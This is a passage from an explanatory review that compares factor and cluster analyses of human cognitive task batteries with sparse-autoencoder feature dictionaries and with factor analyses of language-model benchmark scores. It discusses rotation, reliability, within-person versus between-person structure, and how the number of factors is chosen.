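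In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined the data from these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. They sorted each model's vectors into clusters and measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that represent words before context is taken into account, and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and another early method scored close to the large models.

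Agreement on typicality was much weaker. If a model represented "bird" as people do, typical birds should be closer to the category than unusual ones. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the broad boundaries of human categories but miss much of their inner structure.

The evidence for the typicality result is narrow, because the main comparison used vectors taken before the model does any processing. The result also concerns distances between vectors, and a model might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if asked. The finding that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories partly results from the method. The clustering procedure selects groups that are compact in the model's own space, while people formed the human categories without reference to that space.

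The agreement on broad categories is weak evidence about granularity, because Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories. The result shows that when the vectors are divided into that many groups, the groups resemble human ones. It doesn't show that this number fits the vectors better than half or twice as many would. The word2vec result also suggests that much of this structure is already present in which words people use together, so some of the agreement may reflect the shared language more than any similarity between models and minds.

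## What did data-driven studies of human task batteries find?

Psychologists explain behaviour with capacities such as working memory, attention and self-control. In *Cognitive Ontology*, Klein (2024) uses the title phrase to mean the set of entities that a theory of the mind takes to exist. For example, a theory that people read a word either by recognising it or by sounding it out has two decoding processes in its ontology. Many of these constructs are decades older than the brain scans and large datasets that researchers now use to test them.

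### Brain regions and textbook capacities

The current debate dates largely from a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston. Naming a picture, reading Braille and deciding whether two words rhyme all activate the same brain regions, though any traditional theory would distinguish them. Conversely, tasks that should involve the same process sometimes activate quite different regions.

Price and Friston wanted descriptions of brain regions that work in both directions, so that a person's task predicts which regions are active and the active regions predict the task. They proposed giving each region a function abstract enough to cover everything that activates it. For one region that responds during many tasks, they suggested "sensorimotor integration", because those tasks all seem to combine perception with movement. That description fits whenever the region is active, but it is much less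 informative than "naming a picture".

Russell Poldrack and his collaborators went further and proposed rebuilding the list of mental capacities from data. As Klein describes it, the most radical view is that psychology is like alchemy before modern chemistry, and most of its categories are wrong. A milder view keeps the traditional categories that brain imaging can reliably distinguish.

Critics reply that a correct list of capacities need not match brain regions one to one. A tennis forehand combines many simpler operations, so nobody should expect to find a forehand region, and even a simple operation might depend on several regions. Klein also reports a more general objection, that researchers can't separate a list of capacities from a list of tasks. Someone who thinks recognising faces is one kind of object recognition will use different methods from someone who thinks it is a separate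 ability, and the two may produce different lists. This objection applies to studies of behaviour as much as to brain scans.

### Fifty-nine measures and 522 people

The most thorough attempt to derive such a list from behaviour concerns self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 37 tasks and 22 surveys to 522 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the surveys, people described themselves, for instance how impulsive they are, while the tasks measured their performance. In a stop-signal task, for example, people press a key when they see a shape but must hold back if a signal follows it.

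The battery deliberately included measures of personality, working memory and other abilities as well as self-regulation. Researchers who give people only impulsivity tests may discover that impulsivity has several parts, but they are unlikely to discover that the concept itself is flawed.

Most tasks and surveys produced more than one score, for a total of 193 scores, 129 from tasks and 64 from surveys. A group of 150 participants repeated the whole battery within four months, which showed how stable each score was.

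Many of the task scores came from the drift-diffusion model, which treats a quick choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. Zmigrod, Eisenberg and colleagues (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes*, explain its three main quantities:

- *Drift rate* is the speed at which a person accumulates evidence.
- *Threshold* is the amount of evidence the person needs before answering, so cautious people have a higher one.
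- *Non-decision time* is the time spent on perceiving the stimulus and making the movement.

Two people with the same average reaction time can therefore have quite different scores. One may gather evidence slowly, while the other gathers it quickly but waits for more before responding.

Eisenberg and colleagues first checked whether tasks and surveys measure the same things. Correlations between task scores and survey scores were weak, and neither set could predict the scores in the other. Both included measures of impulsivity, but a person's impulsivity score on a survey reveals very little about their impulsivity score on a task. The researchers then analysed the two sets separately.

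### Factors and the choice of axes

A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the correlations among scores. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, a single factor could account for much of the pattern. Factor analysis writes each score, measured from its average, as a weighted sum:

score = l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + … + error

Each F is a person's standing on one factor. Each l is a loading, which expresses how strongly the measure depends on that factor.

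The loadings are coordinates, and researchers can turn the axes without changing how well the factors fit the data. Suppose that three tests depend on two uncorrelated factors:

| Test | Loadings on the original axes | Loadings after a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.85, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.85) |
| C | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |

On the original axes, all three tests load on the first factor, so a researcher might call it "general ability", and test C looks like a pure measure of it. After rotation, A and B each have their own factor, no general factor remains, and C looks like a mixture.

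Both versions fit equally well. The factors account for 72% of the variance in test A in both, because 0.6² + 0.6² and 0.85² are both about 0.72. The predicted correlation between A and C is also the same, since 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.85 × 0.57 are both about 0.48. More scores on these three tests could not show which pair of axes is correct.

The choice of axes is only partly a convention, because the data determine how the tests lie relative to one another. Researchers usually pick a rotation that gives most tests a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. If the tests cluster in a few directions, this rotation follows a real pattern in the scores. But the pattern depends on which tests the researchers used. Adding ten more tests like C would make an axis through C look like the natural choice.

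The number of factors also depends on the criterion used to choose it. Eisenberg and colleagues chose 12 factors for the surveys and 5 for the tasks using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Other criteria gave a range of numbers that overlapped with these, and the researchers accept that no single number is best.

### What the factors contained

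One of the five task factors covered only temporal discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Three others corresponded closely to drift rate, threshold and non-decision time. The fifth, called Strategic Information Processing, covered slower tasks that leave room for strategy, including tests of working memory, general intelligence and risk-taking.

Working memory therefore had no factor of its own. Response inhibition, the ability to suppress an action, did not have one either. Its standard measure, the reaction time to a stop signal, loaded on the same factor as non-decision time.

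The survey factors were closer to textbook categories. Most matched an existing questionnaire scale, such as financial risk-taking, or combined several similar ones, as the sensation-seeking factor did. However, self-control had no factor of its own. The nearest factor, Goal-Directedness, combined it with setting goals, thinking about the future and grit.

Working memory and self-control may still be real constructs. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the direction of each factor depends on the rotation, so a real construct may lie between the axes, where it would show up as a group of measures with similar loadings.

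### Cutting the tree

Such a group is a cluster. To find clusters, the researchers defined the distance between two measures as

distance = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between their loadings. The formula ignores the sign of r because an impulsivity scale and a self-control scale may measure the same thing in opposite directions. The algorithm joins the closest measures first, then joins the resulting groups, and continues until a single tree contains everything.

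A made-up example with four measures shows what the tree leaves open. Suppose that two verbal memory scores are 0.1 apart, that caution in a stop-signal task and caution in other quick tasks are 0.3 apart, and that every other pair is 0.7 apart. Researchers get clusters by cutting the tree at some distance, and four results are possible:

| Distance at which they cut | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | four single measures |
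| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | verbal memory; stop-signal caution; other caution |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | verbal memory; caution |
| Above 0.7 | one cluster with everything |

The tree is the same in every row, but caution is one category in the third row and two in the second. A researcher might sensibly prefer the third row because it holds over the widest range of distances, but the researcher has to add that rule to the analysis.

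Eisenberg and colleagues write that their hierarchy has "no intrinsic cut points, and thus no objective clusters". Their algorithm cut each branch at a height suited to its shape and produced 12 survey clusters and 15 task clusters. Cutting the whole tree at one height, chosen to give the same number of clusters, produced nearly the same groups, with agreement of 0.88 for surveys and 0.91 for tasks, where 1 is perfect. However, the clusters were about equally well separated at most other heights, so the data gave little reason to prefer 15 task clusters to a somewhat larger or smaller number.

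Self-control reappeared in the survey tree as a branch with two clusters, one mainly about impulsivity and the other about attitudes to long-term goals. The researchers take this as a sign that self-control is a reasonable higher-level construct, at least for organising survey measures. Working memory was spread over two task clusters, one containing verbal tests, such as remembering a string of digits, and the other containing tests of memory for positions. Both clusters also contained measures of decision-making.

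The two kinds of caution in the made-up example are based on a real result. On most trials of a stop-signal task, no signal appears, and the task is like any other quick-response task. But threshold scores from these trials clustered separately from threshold scores in other tasks. Eisenberg and colleagues infer that people adopt a different strategy when they know they may have to stop. No textbook construct had predicted this division, which is finer than any of the five factors.

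### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

If self-regulation is a real trait, measures of it should predict outcomes in people's lives. Participants reported on their drinking, smoking, drug use, weight, mental health and income, and the researchers condensed the answers into eight outcome scores. They fitted each predictive model to about 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group. R² is the share of variation in an outcome that the model's predictions accounted for.

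| Predictors | Average R² | Highest R² | Outcomes predicted better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 survey factors | 0.10 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 task factors | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4 of 8 |

Even for the four outcomes that tasks could predict, the average R² was only 0.03.

Different survey factors also predicted different outcomes. Emotional Control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was related to risk perception, reward sensitivity and two kinds of risk-taking. If self-regulation were a single trait, it should have helped predict most of the outcomes. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is not a coherent construct and may be a label for many different situations in which desires conflict with goals.

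The advantage of surveys may be partly an illusion, because the outcomes were also self-reported. People who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because they drink, and in that case the survey would be measuring their drinking indirectly.

The task factors are, however, related to some things outside the laboratory. About two years later, Zmigrod and colleagues surveyed 334 of the same people about politics, nationalism, religion and dogmatism. Conservatism and nationalism were associated with greater caution on the tasks and lower scores for strategic information processing, while dogmatism was associated with slower accumulation of evidence. Because the task scores are not self-reports, these associations can't come from a bias shared by two self-reports. They support a possibility that Eisenberg and colleagues had left open, that the tasks measure real differences between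 people that matter little for health and income.

### Unreliable tasks and missing measures

Poor measurement might explain why tasks did so badly. Scores that change a lot from one session to the next can't correlate strongly with anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, average retest reliability was 0.80 for survey scores but only 0.45 for task scores.

Low reliability can make a moderate relationship look weak. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.80 and reflect exactly the same trait, the highest correlation we can expect between them is √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.60. If the true correlation is 0.5, we would observe about 0.30.

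Unreliability accounts for much of the difference in how well the factors fit. The survey factors explained 58% of the variance in survey scores, while the task factors explained only 23% in task scores. Correcting for unreliability raised these figures to 86% and 68%.

Unreliability is a much weaker explanation for the failure to predict outcomes. A factor score pools many noisy measures, so chance errors partly cancel out. The task factor scores predicted almost nothing even though their average reliability was 0.82, close to the 0.86 for surveys.

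The objection that the factors depend on which measures went into the battery is harder to answer. When Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one task or survey at a time, some omissions changed the factors considerably. For instance, the Agreeableness factor depended on a single personality questionnaire.

The researchers think that if their battery had not included non-decision times, stop-signal reaction times would probably have formed a strong factor of their own, which psychologists would have interpreted as response inhibition. The textbook construct of response inhibition might therefore result from testing too narrow a range of abilities. An even broader battery might likewise merge or divide the new factors. The gap between tasks and surveys could also narrow if someone found measures that correlate with both.

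The clusters are less robust than the factors. To test the clusters, the researchers generated 5,000 slightly altered sets of loadings, each time leaving out a random fifth of the scores. The clustering was moderately sensitive to these changes, and the researchers advise treating the clusters with caution. Four of the 15 task clusters were small and so mixed that the researchers could not name them. These may be noise or real groupings that psychology has not yet named.

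Eisenberg and colleagues could group the measures in more than one way. They had registered a plan to use a network of correlations, but after trying it they switched to factor analysis and clustering, partly because psychologists know factor analysis better and partly because it places every measure in a common space.

Correlations across people also reveal only how people differ, whatever tasks a battery includes. If everyone had exactly the same working memory capacity, no factor for it would appear, although everyone would be using it. Failing to find a factor is therefore weak evidence that people lack the corresponding mental process.

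### How often factor structures replicate

Executive functions, the abilities people use to control their own thoughts and actions, offer a better test of whether such structures hold up across studies. Psychologists have used the term very freely. One review found 68 named components, which fell to 18 once its authors had removed overlaps. The best-known model, which Akira Miyake and colleagues published in 2000, has three factors:

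- *inhibition*, which suppresses automatic responses;
- *updating*, which keeps the contents of working memory current; and
- *shifting*, which switches between tasks.

Miyake and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tests belong to which factor and then check how well that model fits. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, gathered the studies that had used this method since. They covered 46 samples with 9,756 people, and the researchers had settled on quite different models:

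| Accepted model | Samples |
|---|---|
| One factor | 8 |
| Two factors | 18 |
| Three factors | 14 |
| Four or five factors | 2 |
| Nested factors | 4 |

A nested model has one general factor that affects every test, plus specific factors for updating and shifting. It has no factor for inhibition because, in the study that introduced the model, the general factor accounted for everything the inhibition tests had in common. The model therefore doesn't distinguish inhibition from general executive control, whereas another popular model treats inhibition as one of three separate abilities.

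The number of factors tended to increase with age. Models for preschool children had one or two factors, while models for schoolchildren most often had three. This might mean that a single ability divides as children develop, but the increase may partly reflect the length of the test batteries. Studies of children often used only two tests for each function, because young children can't sit through a long battery, and a separate factor is hard to detect with so few tests.

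Karr and colleagues then estimated how often each model would be accepted if researchers repeated the studies. They had the correlations among tests for 21 samples, and proceeded as follows:

1. Treat the published correlations as the true ones for the whole population.
2. Simulate 5,000 new samples of the same size as the original.
3. Fit seven competing models to each simulated sample.
4. Count how often each model gives a usable solution and meets the usual standards of fit.

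Under lenient standards, the models that the original researchers had accepted passed in an average of 33 to 36% of the simulated samples for children and adolescents and 37 to 44% of those for adults. Under strict standards, the averages were 8 to 15%. A team that repeated its study on the same population would therefore usually have failed to confirm its own model.

No other model did much better. Among adults, the nested model passed most often, in about 41% of simulated samples under lenient standards, compared with 25 to 32% for the three-factor model. Among children and adolescents, the one-factor model passed most often, in 32 to 36% of samples.

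Nearly all the published models fitted their data very well, although most samples were too small to make this likely. On average, even a perfectly correct model would have had only a 44% chance of passing a statistical test for close fit. Karr and colleagues therefore suspect that journals have favoured well-fitting models, some of which fitted by luck. If so, the published correlations are biased in the models' favour, and studies with new participants might confirm the models even less often than the simulations did.

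However, a low pass rate doesn't prove a model false, because a correct model can fail when samples are small and tests measure their factor poorly. In the adult studies, tests that were all supposed to measure inhibition had an average correlation of only 0.16. Studies also scored the same test differently. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and 16 studies of adults derived six different scores from it. With data like these, the three-factor model or any of several rivals could be correct and still fail most of the time.

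### Domains from 18,155 brain-imaging articles

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, revisited the problem that Price and Friston had raised. They collected 18,155 brain-imaging articles and recorded which of 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks each article used, and in which of 118 brain structures it reported activity.

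They then measured how much more often each term and structure occurred together than chance would predict. Suppose that 1% of articles mention a face identification task and 10% report activity in the left amygdala. If the two were unrelated, 0.1% of articles would have both. If 0.4% do, the two occur together four times as often as expected. This method gives weight to specific links even when few articles contain them.

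The researchers grouped brain structures with similar links and gave each group the terms that best represented it. They call a group with its terms a domain. They repeated this for every number of domains from 2 to 50. For each result, they tested whether terms predicted brain structures and structures predicted terms in articles the method had not used, whether articles within a domain resembled one another more than they resembled articles in other domains, and whether each domain was a good summary of the individual articles assigned to it.

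Sets of 6, 8 and 22 domains did particularly well on the three criteria combined. With six, a single "memory" domain covered both memory and emotion. With eight, it split into a memory domain centred on the hippocampus and an emotion domain centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory split further into separate domains for encoding and recall and for memories of facts and of events. The method computes each set of domains afresh, so the finer domains need not fit inside the broader ones. They largely did, which is some evidence of a real hierarchy. Brain structures involved in language, by contrast, kept much the same terms throughout.

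Beam and colleagues say that there is no "optimal" set of domains, because the best number depends on the purpose. They used six for most of their comparisons, partly because a short list is easier to interpret.

They compared these six domains with two expert-written lists. One was the DSM, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The other was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that describes mental illness in terms of basic brain systems. Links between terms and brain structures held up better in new articles for the data-driven domains than for either expert list. The domain boundaries also differed. RDoC has separate domains for positive and negative emotion, whereas the data-driven domains distributed emotional terms among memory, reward and cognition.

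Some of this advantage was to be expected, since the method chose its domains to fit links in the same literature. The articles also reflect the old categories, because researchers design studies around established constructs and describe the results in established terms. Beam and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building domains from the terms alone, without the brain data. These domains were more similar to both expert lists than the original ones were, which suggests that the brain data moved the domains away from the established terms.

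Brain scans are also too coarse to separate some populations of neurons. The six-domain version has one circuit for pleasant and unpleasant emotion, but recordings from neurons in the rodent amygdala show separate populations for the two. The procedure assigns each structure to exactly one domain, although some regions, such as the insula, are active in a very wide range of tasks.

### Work since 2023

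Recent studies have mostly added to the doubts about executive functions without producing an agreed replacement. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, used a meta-analysis to question whether the three-factor model is adequate. They prefer network models, which describe direct connections between tests and don't need a hidden factor behind them.

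The general factor in the nested model is also disputed. Its proponents interpret it as the ability to keep a goal in mind. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* (2024) argues that it reflects only how fast people take in information. If so, the factor has little to do with control in particular, even though psychologists named it after control. The drift rate measures something close to this speed, and Eisenberg and colleagues had also found a broad factor for it across quick tasks.

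Evidence from young children gives more support to separate abilities. Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) combined factor-analytic studies of toddlers and preschool children and found a correlation of 0.66 between working memory and inhibition. They conclude that the two are closely related but distinguishable. However, the two share about 44% of their variance, so one could also describe them as a single broad ability with two parts.

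Researchers still use the three-factor framework of inhibition, updating and shifting. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (2026), which follows people from adolescence into adulthood, builds on it. Even researchers who doubt that it is the only possible framework have a reason to keep it, because a shared framework makes results easier to compare.

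*A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) examines RDoC with 84 whole-brain activity maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Each map belongs to a particular task, so the data are better for linking tasks to brain activity than those of Beam and colleagues, who could only match all the terms in an article with all the activity it reported.

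Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, released brain scans of 103 people who performed nine self-regulation tasks in the scanner. They also asked the participants to complete about ten hours of the earlier battery online. Because both kinds of data come from the same people, researchers can check whether tasks that group together in the behavioural data, such as those that call for the same kind of caution, also activate the same parts of the brain.

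## How far does the comparison between feature dictionaries and task batteries hold?

Eisenberg and colleagues had to choose how many factors to keep and where to cut their tree, much as anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the number of latents. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, make part of this comparison. In both papers, language models are the test-takers, and benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, form the battery. Maimon and colleagues call the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. Extending the analogy to the latents inside a single network is an inference from how the two methods work, and neither paper tests it.

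### Matching the parts

| | Sparse autoencoder | Battery of tests | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | dictionary size and L0 | number of factors, or height of the tree cut | partial |
| Material | training text | choice of tests | close |
| Check on stability | new random seed | new draw of participants, or one test left out | partial |
| Preference for simplicity | sparsity penalty | rotation | partial |
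| Names | chosen after looking at the inputs that activate a latent | chosen after looking at the tests that load on a factor | close |

The two methods change the level of detail in different ways. Eisenberg and colleagues reduced 129 task scores to 5 factors, whereas Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. Cutting a cluster tree lower down divides the existing clusters but still leaves each measure in exactly one cluster. A tree can therefore reproduce a clean split, but not a "blue square" latent with two parents. It can't reproduce absorption either, because dividing a general cluster replaces it with its parts, so it never remains alongside a piece it has lost.

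Factor analysis offers a closer parallel to absorption. In the nested model of executive functions, inhibition has no factor of its own because the general factor took its place. The replacement went the other way in the case of "short", where a specific latent took over from the general one.

The stability checks also differ. Training a dictionary with a new seed changes the course of training but not the data. Eisenberg and colleagues instead repeated their factor analysis on random resamples of the data, and the loadings hardly changed. Training dictionaries on different texts, as Peng and colleagues did, is a better counterpart to that check. The 42% of latents that two seeds shared is therefore not comparable to the stability of the human factors.

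The comparison holds well for labels, which can fit most cases and still mislead anyone who assumes they cover all of them. Latent 6510, which appears to detect words that begin with S, misses "short", and Eisenberg and colleagues' "Caution" cluster leaves out the caution scores from stop-signal tasks. The cluster's omission follows a rule, though, so it is more like a split than absorption.

The comparison also holds for the effect of the material used. The choice of tests affects which factors appear, and the dictionary's training text can affect which concepts get a latent. In both fields, a missing factor or latent is therefore weak evidence that the corresponding ability or concept is absent.

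### Differences between people and structure within a person

A task battery shows how people differ from one another, while an autoencoder captures how one network's activations vary from input to input. The comparison is weakest on this point, which matters most for conclusions about the model.

Psychologists have long argued about whether patterns in test scores across people reveal how each person produces answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that they do not. If people at a certain level of intelligence answer a test item correctly 70% of the time, each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest always get it wrong. One round of testing gives the same result in both cases, so a factor model can fit the scores perfectly without showing how any one person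 produces an answer.

Their main example is the sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower." A standard factor model gives each person one fixed position on the factor, and something that never varies within a person can't explain variation within that person. The model therefore supports the sentence only as a comparison between Einstein and someone else with a lower position, not as a claim about what went on in Einstein's head.

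Borsboom and colleagues then describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, recalls how to add, tries several rules and writes down 13. General intelligence describes how people differ in the outcome and is not one of these steps.

A person's height explains their reach because a change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Someone who puts on platform shoes can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that a change in one person's general intelligence likewise has the same effect as a difference in general intelligence between two people.

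The fact that a model fits a population does not make it likely that most individuals in it have the same structure. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which Peter Molenaar and others gave each person a different factor model, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores at a single moment, a model with one or two factors still fitted extremely well.

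The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to this argument in 2015, saying that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within a person. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger had clearly stated the strong assumptions such models need. Even if Weinberger is right, researchers still have to show that a particular factor is a cause.

In 2004 Molenaar put the problem in terms of ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain that results about a population carry over to individuals only if the process is stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning they are the same for everyone. In one of their examples, every person feels less anxious after a drink, yet the people who drink more are more anxious. Someone who studied only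 the differences between people would wrongly conclude that a drink makes a person more anxious. Molenaar concluded that psychology was incomplete without the study of individuals over time.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues tested this directly in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020). They had 101 young adults do the same nine tasks, covering working memory, memory for events and speed of perception, on about 100 days over six months. For each person, they calculated which scores rose and fell together from day to day. These structures varied from person to person and differed greatly from the structure usually found between people. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, although working memory contributed the largest share of the common variation in both.

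Emotions show a similar gap. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes data in which people who felt more fear also avoided situations more, but it also notes that a few individuals were less likely to avoid a situation when they were afraid.

A self-control process may operate within a person even if self-control has no factor of its own in a task battery. The missing factor is even weaker grounds for concluding that a language model lacks a corresponding unit. Conversely, a latent splitting inside one network is not evidence of whether networks differ from one another along one dimension or two.

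The closer human counterpart of an autoencoder is the psychologist Raymond Cattell's P-technique, in which researchers test one person many times and analyse how that person's scores vary together. A trained network suits this method better than a person does, because its weights stay the same between inputs. Schmiedek and colleagues' participants improved with practice, and what the tests measured also seemed to change. The correlation between the perceptual speed tasks and a standard test of the same ability fell from 0.58 before the daily sessions to 0.28 afterwards.

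Fixed weights don't make different networks alike, however, and Peng and colleagues found few close matches between the latents for two embedding models.

### Why sparsity can fix the axes

Researchers can rotate ordinary factors freely because the factors have to account only for the correlations among the tests. In the standard model with uncorrelated factors, the correlations are

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

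Here Λ is the table of loadings, Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ contains the variance specific to each test. A rotation Q turns the loadings into ΛQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The predicted correlations are the same for every rotation, so they can't favour one.

A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation separately, using few latents. Suppose that half of a network's activations are (1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1). With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one latent firing at 1 reconstructs each activation. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Reconstructing (1, 0) then takes both latents at 0.71, for a total activity of 1.41. Reconstructing (0, 1) would take one latent at 0.71 and the other at −0.71, but the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't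 be negative. The rotated dictionary is worse, so one pair of axes does suit these data better than the other.

This is why theorems such as those of Peng and colleagues and of Nelson and colleagues can establish that a sparse dictionary is unique, or nearly so, under stated conditions. It also explains why Leask and colleagues could move latents from one dictionary to another without first transforming their directions. Researchers have to align two factor solutions before comparing them, because the solutions may differ only by a rotation.

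Psychologists also favour simplicity when they rotate factors, but they don't assume that most people lack most abilities. The sparsity penalty makes the equivalent assumption about latents, which is that each is inactive on most inputs. It also affects what the autoencoder learns, whereas psychologists rotate factors after fitting the model.

The freedom to rotate factors is therefore no reason to think that a network lacks privileged directions. But a unique dictionary can still be wrong, because the preference for sparsity that picks out the axes in this example also favours absorption when one feature never occurs without another.

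### Recording and intervening

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, then rerun the model on the same input with a single intermediate value changed, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

Researchers can test whether a latent is a cause within one system by moving an activation along the latent's direction and observing the output. Height passes this kind of test, since platform shoes can move Einstein along that dimension, but general intelligence has not passed it. Chanin and colleagues gathered evidence of this kind by intervening on latent 1085, which had absorbed the S in "short".

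If turning off a latent changes the output, that still doesn't show that the latent is one whole concept. Turning off half of a concept, or a mixture of two, may also change the output. Interventions can correct a label, as they did for "short", without showing how finely the model divides its subject matter.

### Language models as test-takers

The true counterpart of a human battery is a table of scores with one row for each language model and one column for each benchmark. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed such a table for 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, but the overall fit was poor, at 0.70 on a common index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

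Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor. This was part of the evidence for separate abilities, because a single ability could not easily produce both differences.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a 2024 analysis of a larger table by Ilić and Gignac. They tried to group benchmarks by a leading theory of human abilities, with separate factors for areas such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get an acceptable fit, so the human constructs did not transfer to this set of language models. The factor model they accepted had one general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

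| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | acceptable fit, after a model based on human abilities failed |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | each factor explains more than one test's worth of variance, and together they reach 85% |
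| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | comparison with random data |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | each component explains more than one test's worth of variance |

The studies used different models and tests, so the numbers in the fourth column needn't match. But even within one dataset, the number of factors depends on the criterion used to choose it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 questionnaire items. A comparison with random data suggested 19 factors, many of which seemed to reflect the method, and the final analysis kept five because of their fit, replicability and interpretability. The gap between the models' self-reports and behavior resembles the one Eisenberg and colleagues found between people's survey answers and task performance. Maimon and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their eight factors represent the one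 correct level of detail.

Studies also name their factors differently. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Burnell and colleagues found that it loaded on their reasoning factor. Maimon and colleagues used a version in which models write out their answers, and it aligned with a factor for following instructions and generating text. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) kept three factors and named one "misconception resistance" because TruthfulQA loaded on it most strongly. The three results are compatible, since the studies used different models and other tests, but they make it hard to treat any of these names as the name of an ability.

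A test can also measure something different in a model than in a person. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted a spatial working memory test in which people search boxes for hidden tokens while remembering where they have looked. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, so they had nothing to remember. Remembering was the hard part for people, whose average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they had the record too. Some models did badly even with the record, so forgetting can't explain their low scores. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version and 0.99 when text accompanied the images, although the text added no information about the boxes.

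How researchers express the scores can change the factors too. In Kearns's ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and it was closely related to model size. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for size. He then corrected the scores for guessing and stretched the differences near the top and bottom of each scale. On a test with two possible answers, the formula is

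log((score − 0.5) / (1 − score))

On the transformed scale, a rise from 75% to 95% counts as 2.2 units, and a rise from 95% to 99% as another 1.7. When Kearns transformed the scores and added model size to the analysis, two factors with shares of 41% and 36% replaced the dominant factor. The shares were nearly the same, 41% and 37%, when he transformed the scores without adding size, so the new scale seems to have caused most of the change. The new factors were still related to size.

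It is also unclear what population the models represent. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Krakauer adds that each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. If early models fail at everything and later ones succeed at everything, all the benchmarks will correlate, whatever abilities they involve.

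That trend may explain much of Krakauer's general component, which accounted for 90% of the variance. When he divided the models by period, the share was 92% for the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for the four from September 2024 onwards. The drop might mean that models had become more specialised, but the groups are small and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Borsboom and colleagues' argument applies to all these studies, so finding a "reasoning" factor across 29 models does not show that any one of them has a reasoning unit. With language models, though, researchers could test for one. They could take tasks that load together across models, find which latents or directions the tasks depend on inside one model, and check whether changing these affects performance on all the tasks. If it did, the factor would describe something within that model as well as a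 difference between models. If not, the tasks might correlate only because developers tend to improve performance on them together.

### Rival classifications

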